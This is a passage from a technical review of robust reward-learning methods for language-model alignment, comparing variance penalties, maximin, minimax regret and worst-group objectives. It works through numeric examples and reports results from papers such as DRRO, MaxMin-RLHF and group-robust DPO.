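With k = 0.1, the variance penalty gives A, B and C scores of −2.5, 2.7 and 3, so the agent chooses C. But the maximin mixture of one sixth A and five sixths B has an expected return of 10/3, which beats C whichever function is right. A rule that adjusts each response separately cannot account for this. The variance penalty gives the mixture 1.8, the weighted average of −2.5 and 2.7. The ensemble minimum gives it 0, and the exact effective reward at β = 2 gives it 0.9.

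Changing k does not help. An average of adjusted rewards is never higher than the best of them, so without a KL penalty the agent gains nothing by mixing responses. It gives A if k is below 0.027 and C if k is higher.

A whole-policy rule penalises the variance of the policy's return. With the same k = 0.1, the best policy gives A about 26% of the time and B otherwise, for a mean return of 3.5. The penalty for each response is then 2k times the covariance between its reward and the policy's return. A's penalty is 1.67, while B gets a bonus of 0.33 because its reward is high under r4, where the policy's return is low. Both have an adjusted reward of 3.33, above C's 3.

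Per-response penalties are never smaller than the corresponding whole-policy penalties, because the imaginary opponent has more freedom when attacking each response separately. The opponent can then emphasise r4 when scoring A and r1 when scoring B, although at most one of those functions is right. Against a whole policy, the opponent has to use the same distribution over reward functions for every response.

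Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the whole-policy approach to language models. Their method, AdvPO, treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features e(y) in the reward model's last layer. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the true weights are assumed to lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. A per-response penalty would charge each response b · √(e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(y)), where b is the size of the ellipsoid and M summarises the features in the comparison data. AdvPO charges the policy

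b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average of the features of the policy's responses minus the average for a set of acceptable reference responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than charging each response separately. During training, the charge for a single response is b · e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ g / √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), which is negative if the response offsets the policy's current uncertainty. The developer can therefore keep an ordinary optimizer but must update the charges as the policy changes.

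A per-response penalty is the same whether reward errors are independent across prompts or shared. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and the reward of each answer has a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent, the average reward has a standard deviation of only 0.3. If they all come from one mistake, such as overrating long answers, the average's standard deviation is still 3. The shared mistake is much more dangerous because a policy can exploit it on every prompt.

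Per-response penalties have an advantage when the developer knows little about how errors are correlated. If each adjusted reward is a lower bound on the true reward, the average of the adjusted rewards is a lower bound on the policy's return, whatever the correlations. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, use this argument for rules that assign medical treatments to patients. They lower each recorded outcome by an upper bound on how much it might overstate the patient's true benefit. They point out that this changes the ranking of treatment rules only if it affects some rules more than others.

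Whole-policy methods have to estimate these correlations. With only a few reward models, an optimizer may find combinations of responses whose errors cancel by chance. Adding one more reward model that scores both A and B badly could remove the mixture's advantage over C.

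## The case for measuring loss against a reference point

Maximin, CVaR and the uncertainty penalties all discourage an agent from choosing responses that score badly under some plausible reward function. To decide which scores are bad, the agent must compare a score under one function with a score under another. Preference comparisons provide no evidence about how to do this, because they reveal only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. A designer therefore has to supply a reference point, and different reference points can lead to opposite choices.

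### A free constant for every prompt

Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change the comparisons it predicts, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that separately trained reward models may end up with different constants, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. If one model in five scores every response to a prompt 100 points below the others, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other four have no influence. Averaging the scores avoids the problem, as does training the models on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings.

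The same gap appears when the evidence is a designer's hand-written reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their posterior stays the same if the features of every route in the training environment shift by the same amount. Under each sampled reward function, this shift adds a constant to the reward of every route, and the constant can differ between samples.

In the example with three responses and four reward functions, adding 20 to every score under r4 made the maximin agent always give A. Other constants produce other policies. If the constant is c, an agent that gives A with probability p and B otherwise expects 2 + 8p under r1, r2 and r3, and 6 − 16p + c under r4. These are equal at

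p = (4 + c) / 24.

The agent gives A one time in six when c = 0, never when c = −4, and always when c = 20. Values of c between −4 and 20 can produce any other probability. All these versions of r4 represent the same preferences and fit every comparison equally well, so "the worst case" is not well defined until someone chooses the constants.

### Centring and baselines

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training. They add a small penalty to the loss for each comparison,

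η · ( r(chosen) + r(rejected) )²,

which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. For a single pair this leaves the difference alone, so scores of 10 and 2 become 4 and −4. The developer has to do this for each model before combining them, since shifting the scores after taking the minimum is too late.

Centring makes the scores comparable by convention, and the convention depends on which responses the raters saw. The maximin agent gives A half the time if the four functions are centred on the pair A and B, but one time in 12 if they are centred on B and C.

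A designer can instead cancel the constants by subtracting a baseline policy's return, as BROIL's baseline version does. The choice of baseline still matters, as the maximin policies for the example show:

| What the agent measures its return against | Probability of A (otherwise B) |
|---|---|
| Always giving A | 1 |
| Always giving B | 0 |
| Always giving C | 1/6 |
| Giving A, B and C equally often | 7/18 |
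| The best response under each function | 1/3 |

A baseline suits a designer who has a policy worth protecting, such as the model already in use. For a designer without one, the option in the last row is the obvious alternative because it doesn't require picking a policy.

### Minimax regret

The last row measures regret against the best policy in hindsight, the loss that Ramachandran and Amir averaged over the posterior. The minimax-regret agent chooses the policy whose highest regret over the plausible reward functions is lowest. Regan and Boutilier applied this rule to agents with partly known rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009). They credit the idea to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

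Under r1, r2 and r3 the best response is A, with a score of 10, and under r4 it is B, with a score of 6. If the agent gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its regret is 8 − 8p under the first three functions and 16p under r4. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the regret is 16/3 under every function. Giving C some probability doesn't lower the maximum regret. Adding 20 to every score under r4 raises the best return and the agent's return equally, so the regret doesn't change.

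The maximin agent, which gives A one time in six, has a regret of 6.7 under r1, r2 and r3 but 2.7 under r4. It ignores how much it could have earned under the first three functions. The minimax-regret agent corrects this imbalance and raises its mean return from 3.33 to 3.67, but its lowest expected score falls from 3.33 to 0.67. A designer who trusts the zero point and cares about absolute harm may therefore still prefer maximin.

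Regan and Boutilier argue that regret is the more intuitive measure because it counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have done better. Suppose a fifth reward function scores every response −50. Every policy's worst return is then −50, so maximin can't distinguish between them. Every policy has zero regret under this function, so adding it doesn't change the minimax-regret choice. Minimax regret also guarantees that, if the true reward function is in the set, no policy's return exceeds the agent's by more than δ, the agent's highest regret.

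Using regret cancels any constant added to a utility function, but the result still depends on the function's scale. For example, if r4 is multiplied by ten, the agent gives A about 5% of the time instead of 33%.

A designer who has probabilities for the reward functions can use regret without optimising for the worst case. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, also propose minimising a weighted combination of the mean and variance of regret. In the example, the variance is zero at p = 1/3 because the regret there is the same under every reward function. With equal weights on the mean and variance, the best policy gives A about 34% of the time.

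### The cost of finding the worst regret

Minimax regret is easy to compute for a short list of reward functions. The agent finds the best return under each function, then solves one linear program. Computing it becomes hard when the plausible functions fill a region, for example because the designer knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. With 50 unknown rewards, that region has about 10¹⁵ corners. Maximin remains tractable because the opponent chooses only a reward function. For regret, the opponent also chooses a rival policy, and Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

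Regan and Boutilier solve the problem by building up a list of threats:

1. A linear program finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret against the reward functions and rival policies on the list so far.
2. A second program searches the whole region for the reward function and rival that give this policy its highest regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the first program's estimate, the pair joins the list and the process repeats. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

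The list usually stays short, but the second step needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so the exact method works only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the method much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

The effort is worthwhile when the agent can ask questions. In 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier had the agent ask whether a particular reward was above the midpoint of its range. It chose rewards with wide ranges that its own policy, or the rival, would collect often. On average it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions. The ranges still had 68% of their original total width, but the remaining uncertainty could not affect the decision. An agent that used maximin to choose both its policies and its questions did worse, and after the first few questions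 even its worst-case return was lower. This comparison supports using regret to choose questions more than it supports using regret to act without asking any.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds up the search by using the fact that the opponent's rival is always the best policy for some plausible reward function. In the example, only A and B qualify. If the agent lists all such policies in advance, the hard second step becomes a series of small linear programs, which took about a tenth of the time on very small problems. But the list grows rapidly with the number of independent reward parameters. In problems with 64 states, it had about ten policies for four parameters and about 6,100 for eight, and the longer list took 22 hours to find on average. A partial list can be enough. With 256 states and six parameters,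 the first 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. But in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier concede that these lists are generally too long for the method to keep its advantage.

### Robust regret for language models

A language model can produce far too many responses for any of these programs. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the difficulty with a simpler set of reward functions. Their objective, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), is

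min over π of max over P in U of [ max over π′ of J_P(π′) − J_P(π) ].

J_P(π) is the policy's expected return when the reward function is drawn from the distribution P. For each prompt, the ambiguity set U contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward. Since expected return depends only on the mean reward, the opponent can in effect only change the learned scores r̂, by a total of at most δ per prompt. If the policy can treat each prompt separately, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so this split is an approximation.

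For a given policy, the highest regret on a prompt is

δ + max over i of [ r̂_i − δ · π_i ] − Σ π_i · r̂_i,

where π_i is the probability of response i. The opponent spends the whole budget on raising the score of one response that has a high learned score but a low probability. This adds δ(1 − π_i) to the regret, because the policy collects only a share π_i of the increase. Lowering the score of a response that the policy favours never adds more. If the objective were worst-case return instead, the opponent would lower the score of the policy's most probable response, and the agent would maximise Σ π_i · r̂_i − δ · max π_i. Wang and colleagues call this value-based alternative DRO.

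The best policy for DRRO follows a "water-filling" rule with a threshold t that falls as the budget grows. Every response except the top-scoring one gets probability (r̂_i − t) / δ if its score r̂_i is above t and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the rest. If the learned scores of A, B and C are their posterior means of 5, 3 and 3, the threshold at δ = 6 is 5/3, so B and C each get 22%.

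| Budget δ | DRRO: A, B, C | DRO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 6 | 56%, 22%, 22% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 12 | 44%, 28%, 28% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

DRRO continues to use the learned ranking after DRO has stopped. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, DRRO's true return is at least as high as DRO's with the same budget δ. This result is weaker than it seems, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is better still. The theorem shows only that DRRO is less cautious than DRO for a given δ, in a case where caution has no benefit.

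Neither objective uses any estimate of which scores are uncertain. B and C get the same probability, although only B's score depends on which function is right. With a very large budget, both objectives lead the agent to give every possible response almost equally often, so a language model would produce gibberish. A very large KL penalty would instead return the agent to the reference policy.

Wang and colleagues also bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy near the initial model. DRO's bound depends on how heavily that policy relies on responses that are rare in the comparison data. DRRO's bound depends on how much that policy differs from plausible rival policies on those responses, so any reliance they share cancels out. DRRO's bound isn't always tighter, because two policies can differ by as much as the sum of their separate reliance on rare responses.

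### A bonus instead of a penalty

To train a model, Wang and colleagues differentiate the objective. The result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus of δ for the response with the highest r̂_i − δ · π_i. Since nobody can search every possible response for that maximum, they share the bonus out smoothly, so that response i gets

δ · exp( (r̂_i − δ · π_i) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (r̂_j − δ · π_j) / τ ),

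where a higher τ spreads it more evenly. If a policy always gives A, then at δ = 6 and τ = 2 the bonuses for A, B and C are 0.4, 2.8 and 2.8. The adjusted rewards are 5.4, 5.8 and 5.8, so training begins to shift probability towards B and C. An uncertainty penalty discourages responses that the model may have overrated, whereas this bonus encourages high-scoring responses that the policy neglects.

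Wang and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO, a training algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They estimate the bonus from the 16 responses in the group, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model because they assume the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. The objective has no KL penalty.

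They trained a model with half a billion parameters on a proxy reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. The scores below are improvements over the initial model at the point where each method's gold score peaked, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (an older training algorithm) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
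| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Two other methods, one that discourages unfamiliar responses and one that changes how the reward model represents them, peaked at 0.96 and 0.87.

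The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 overstates the advantage of regret over value. DRO had the same budget information as DRRO, but a given budget makes DRO much more cautious than DRRO, as in the three-response example. With a budget of zero, DRO is GRPO, which scored 1.27, so DRO's low score shows that its budget was too large. The simpler version of DRRO also did worse than GRPO, which suggests that much of the gain came from sharing the bonus and letting the budget grow. Wang and colleagues tuned these settings with the gold model, trying 20 combinations for the best version. A developer would have no gold model to tune the settings or find the peak.

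The advantage also depended on the proxy's quality. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, the methods' gold scores were much closer together.

### Regret depends on the available options

An old objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent would never take can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent gains a fourth response, E, which scores −20 under r1, r2 and r3 and 14 under r4. The best score under r4 is now 14 instead of 6, so the regret of both A and B under r4 rises by 8. The agent used to give A a third of the time, but now it always gives B, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed. Neither a maximin agent nor one that maximises its average return would change its policy.

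Defenders can reply that E is relevant because it shows that more is at stake if r4 is right. Regan and Boutilier's result about rivals implies that adding or removing an option that is not best under any plausible function leaves the regret of every other policy unchanged. Defenders can also point out that maximin's choice depends on constants that no preference data could determine, whereas the available options are at least facts about the decision. A designer who rejects both kinds of dependence can measure loss against a fixed baseline, whose return doesn't change when new options appear.

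The objection is more serious for language models, whose options include every possible text. Suppose one faulty reward function scores a string of nonsense 1,000 points above everything else, while the other functions score it 20 points below the best response. A policy that gives the nonsense with probability p has a regret of 1,000(1 − p) under the faulty function and, if it is otherwise optimal, 20p under the others. The minimax-regret agent would therefore give the nonsense 98% of the time, whereas a maximin agent with sensibly centred rewards would avoid it. DRRO's budget rules out errors of this size if δ is small. Another solution is to limit both the agent and the policies it is compared with to those near the reference policy, as Wang and colleagues do when they derive their bounds. If no permitted policy gives the nonsense more than once in 10,000 responses, the nonsense can add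 at most about 0.1 to the regret.

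## The case for protecting the worst-off group

So far, this report has treated the plausible reward functions as guesses about one true function. When an agent serves many people, several functions can be true at once, each describing what a different group wants. The mathematics hardly changes, since the agent can still maximise the average score across the functions, the lowest score or a measure of the lower tail. But the reason for caution shifts from the risk of misunderstanding a single goal to fairness towards the people who do badly.

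In the example with three responses and four reward functions, let r1 to r4 describe four equally large groups of users. Response A, which had a 25% chance of harming everyone when the functions were hypotheses in a posterior, now certainly harms a quarter of the users. More comparisons won't remove the differences between the functions, because each is correct for its group. The agent can still learn which group a user belongs to and give A to the first three groups and B to the fourth, for an average score of 9. If it doesn't know the user's group, or if everyone must get the same policy, the groups' interests conflict. Always giving A yields an average score of 5 but leaves the fourth group at −10, while the maximin policy of one sixth A and five sixths B gives every group an expected score of 10/3.

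### How pooled comparisons hide a minority

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option.

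Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Leave it out | 0.55 | 0 | 0.44 |

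If every student picks the response with the higher utility, the response that leaves out the grant wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward, although mentioning the grant has the higher average utility. The comparisons would look the same if low-income students valued the information at 0.1 instead of 1, but leaving it out would then have the higher average, 0.44 against 0.42. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. The fitted reward does give the same ranking as average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response.

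Borda count gives extreme utilities less weight than an average does. This hurts the low-income students in this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count in elections.

### A low quantile and jailbreaks

Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

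P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A wide spread pulls these probabilities towards one half, which is how the comparisons reveal it. The spread measures hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. The formula assumes that the utilities of the two responses vary independently, although the same rater judges both. A second, categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a list of evenly spaced utilities.

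Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not indicate which standard applied to each pair. They then gave the model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
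|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, lowest 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt rates well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its predicted reward distribution is wide and has a very low bottom quantile. Scoring responses by that quantile roughly halved how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer, compared with an ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The fall from 32.1% to 13.4% overstates the benefit, because the distributional models started out worse than the ordinary one. The test measured only which response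 the reward model preferred, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not report how a chatbot trained on these rewards would behave.

The low quantile worked without any record of which standard the raters had used. However, it treats disputes about harm and disputes about taste the same way. If half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, it will favour a medium length that nobody minds much.

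### One policy for every group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward function r_u for each group u and train one policy to maximise

min over u of E_π[r_u(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the expected reward of the group where it is lowest. In the example, a policy that always gives A leaves the fourth group worst off, so training shifts probability to B. Once A's probability falls below one sixth, the other three groups become the worst off, and training shifts probability back to A.

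Like maximin over a posterior, this rule needs a reference point, and the choice of that point can determine which group gets the action it prefers. With the utilities in the Pell Grant table, the worst-off group gets 0.50 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't, so under maximin the chatbot mentions it. But if the developer measures each group's gain against leaving the grant out, mentioning it gives high-income students −0.05, so under maximin the chatbot leaves it out. Under minimax regret, the chatbot would mention it about 95% of the time.

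Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a particular group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They call this an impossibility result for pooled rewards. But when groups want incompatible things, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, and maximin changes which groups bear the shortfall.

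In the first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A small language model (GPT-2) trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin version wrote positive and short ones. This was an easy case, because a review can satisfy both groups.

In the experiment with a larger model of seven billion parameters, GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups had equal numbers of raters, the pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the other's with 70.4%. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies on three pairs of groups. Each cell below gives the two groups' win rates against the original model, with the larger group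 first where the sizes differ.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minority did much better with maximin than with the ten-to-one pooled reward. But the reward models for maximin were based on equal numbers of raters from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the minority gained 2 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The majority did no worse under maximin, which suggests that the experiment barely tested what happens when helping one group hurts another.

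### Giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, protect groups without training a reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the policy π. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison,

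−log sigmoid(m), where m = β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ).

The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all of them. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the training algorithm of that name.) Each group starts with a weight, and every round has four steps:

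1. Draw a group with probability N_g / N, its share of the data, and then one of its comparisons.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss · N / N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, in proportion to the group's weight times N / N_g.

A small group comes up less often, but each of its comparisons counts for more, so group size doesn't affect how fast a group's weight grows on average. Each round, before rescaling, the logarithm of the weight rises on average by η times the group's loss. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, then with η = 0.1 the first will have about 55 times the weight of the second after 100 rounds.

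Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method puts the user's group in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently instead of giving them all one compromise answer. The groups still compete for the model's limited capacity and training. The group with the highest loss is the one whose preferences the model has learned worst, which may not be the group that gets the worst answers.

The difference matters when one group's ratings are noisy. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no policy can bring its average loss below 0.69. For a group that agrees 99% of the time, the minimum is 0.06. The algorithm will keep raising the weight of the divided group, even after the model has learned all it can from that group's ratings. Measuring how far each group's loss is above its own minimum would avoid this, but the developer would have to estimate the minimum.

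In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size achieved much of the improvement. Ramesh and colleagues then trained a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss instead of the logarithmic one. The worst-off country's loss and accuracy both improved, and the gap between countries narrowed. If the countries are numbered in the order they are listed, Egypt and Japan started out worst. Japan had the most data of the five, so a group's size does not show how well a model performs for it.

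This experiment treated each country's most common answer as the "preferred" one, so the method protected national majorities. A Japanese respondent with a minority opinion gained nothing from the extra weight on Japan. Any worst-group objective has this limit, because it protects only predefined groups and averages over the people in them.

### Unlabelled and small groups

Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning each rater to the reward function that makes their choices most probable and refitting each function to its assigned raters. With 60 simulated raters from two groups, the algorithm had placed every rater in the right group after four rounds. But the researchers had told it how many groups there were, and the simulated raters followed clear instructions.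 Real raters belong to many overlapping groups, and someone who makes only one or two comparisons gives little evidence of which ones they belong to.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, instead form six groups by clustering numerical representations of the prompts and responses. This needs no information about the raters, but the groups are kinds of text, which may not correspond to kinds of people. When the proportions of these clusters changed between training and testing, adding only a worst-group objective barely helped. With one model, it raised accuracy on the worst cluster from 76.2% under ordinary DPO to 76.8%. With another, both methods scored 83.4%. Jian and Yang describe Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case of this objective, so the result suggests that reweighting achieves little unless the groups reflect a real difference in preferences.

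Giving a small group more weight does not make up for its lack of data. If a group has given only 20 comparisons, multiplying their weight by 50 makes the model fit those 20 more closely, including any mistakes in them. Jian and Yang's bound on the error of their fitted parameters falls with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. An algorithm that always prioritizes the group with the highest estimated loss may also be prioritizing the group with the noisiest estimate.

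### When the preference data shift

A developer may also worry that future users will differ from the people who supplied the comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two methods that minimise the highest DPO loss over all distributions within a set distance of the one that generates the training data (the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice). WDPO measures that distance by Wasserstein distance, and KLDPO uses KL divergence. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that KL divergence compares probabilities point by point. With a finite dataset, the worst-case distribution under a KL limit can therefore only give more weight to recorded comparisons that the model gets wrong, whereas a Wasserstein limit also allows the comparisons themselves to change slightly.

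Jian and Yang split this uncertainty into three levels, each with its own limit:

- **Groups.** The opponent can change the mix of groups by moving up to a fraction ρ of the total weight. If the limit is below 1/12 in the example, the fourth group's weight stays below a third, and a policy that maximises the worst weighted average reward still always gives A.
- **Prompts.** The opponent can slightly change the numerical representation of each prompt.
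- **Preferences.** The opponent can reverse each recorded choice with a probability of up to ρ, set separately from the limit for groups.

The third level has a simple solution. Reversing a choice changes its loss from −log sigmoid(m) to −log sigmoid(−m), which is higher by exactly m. The opponent therefore reverses choices only when m is positive, and the worst-case loss is

−log sigmoid(m) + ρ · max(0, m).

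Increasing m always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. For ρ below one half, the new loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ) / ρ), which is 2.9 when ρ = 0.05. At that point the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 95%, matching the assumed error rate of 5%.

With all three kinds of shift at once, a model with half a billion parameters reached a worst-cluster accuracy of 76.4% with DPO, 78.8% with WDPO and 79.9% with TPO. For a second model, WDPO was slightly worse than DPO, at 81.2% against 82.6%. When Jian and Yang reversed random training choices, a method designed for that kind of noise did best, but TPO did best when they reversed many of the choices with the largest reward differences.

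### Disagreement about a single response

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies caution when choosing among its responses. It scores each candidate by the entropic risk measure that Hahami and colleagues derived, but applies it to the spread of people's ratings instead of the spread of plausible rewards. One variant picks the candidate with the least disagreement among those whose cautious score is close to the best.

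They show that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is also a worst case, over a different ambiguity set. Let an opponent multiply the weight of each rating R by a factor L that averages 1, with the average of (L − 1)² at most ρ. This average is the chi-squared divergence. The new mean is μ + E[(L − 1)(R − μ)], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that it is at least

μ − √ρ · σ.

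The opponent reaches this value by multiplying each group's weight by L = 1 − √ρ · (R − μ) / σ, provided that no factor is negative. For response A and ρ = 1, this raises the fourth group's weight from 25% to 68%. For response B, reaching the formula's value of 1.3 would require a negative weight on the fourth group, so the true worst case is 2. The mean minus a standard deviation failed the first requirement of coherence because it can imply such negative weights.

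In Zou and colleagues' test with human raters, the variant received an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest estimated mean. The average standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. The average rating rose by about 0.1 on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and 1.0 on the fifth with the most.

The higher average is not evidence for protecting minorities. No rule can get a higher average than picking the response that people truly rate highest on average, so the baseline must have misjudged some of the averages. The cautious rule probably helped by avoiding responses whose quality was hard to estimate. Zou and colleagues also report that CVaR improved, but they calculate it over the worst tenth of prompts, so it does not show whether the same people kept doing badly.

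A rule that assesses each response separately can be too cautious about harm to groups. Suppose each prompt has one response that scores 10 for three groups and −10 for the fourth, and another that scores 3 for all four. If each group is harmed equally often across prompts, always giving the first response produces an average score of 5 for every group. A rule that penalises disagreement on each prompt would select the second response and leave every group with 3. Detecting when the same group is harmed every time requires an objective that tracks groups across prompts.

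### Averaging, maximin and distortion

The usual argument for averaging is that everyone should count equally. Someone who didn't know which of the four groups they belonged to would expect a score of 5 from response A and 10/3 from the maximin policy. If the scores are utilities that already reflect attitudes to risk, that person should choose A. Defenders of maximin reply that real users do know which group they belong to, or soon find out. Under a posterior, one person faces both the chance of 10 and the chance of −10, whereas in a population different people get the 10 and the −10, so the gains don't compensate those who are harmed.

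Maximin can impose large losses on the majority. If the fourth group is one user in a thousand, each of the other 999 users loses 6.7 points so that this one user can gain 13.3. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they suggest a parameter that trades the two off. A weighted sum of the groups' rewards, which *MPO* (2025) presents as the other common approach, requires the designer to choose the weights. In the original example, where the fourth group is a quarter of the users, the maximin policy is also among the best policies for a weighted sum that gives that group a third of the weight instead of a quarter.

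Pooled comparisons may not show which policy has the highest average utility, which is a problem even for a designer who favours averaging. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by distortion, the average utility of the best fixed lottery over responses divided by that of the learned lottery. They build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about Nash learning, which looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons.

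Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers a response with utility u to one with utility v with probability sigmoid(β(u − v)). (This β measures how reliably people choose and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Let F = 2 · sigmoid(β) − 1. The probability that the first response wins minus the probability that it loses is at most

(β / 2) · u − F · v.

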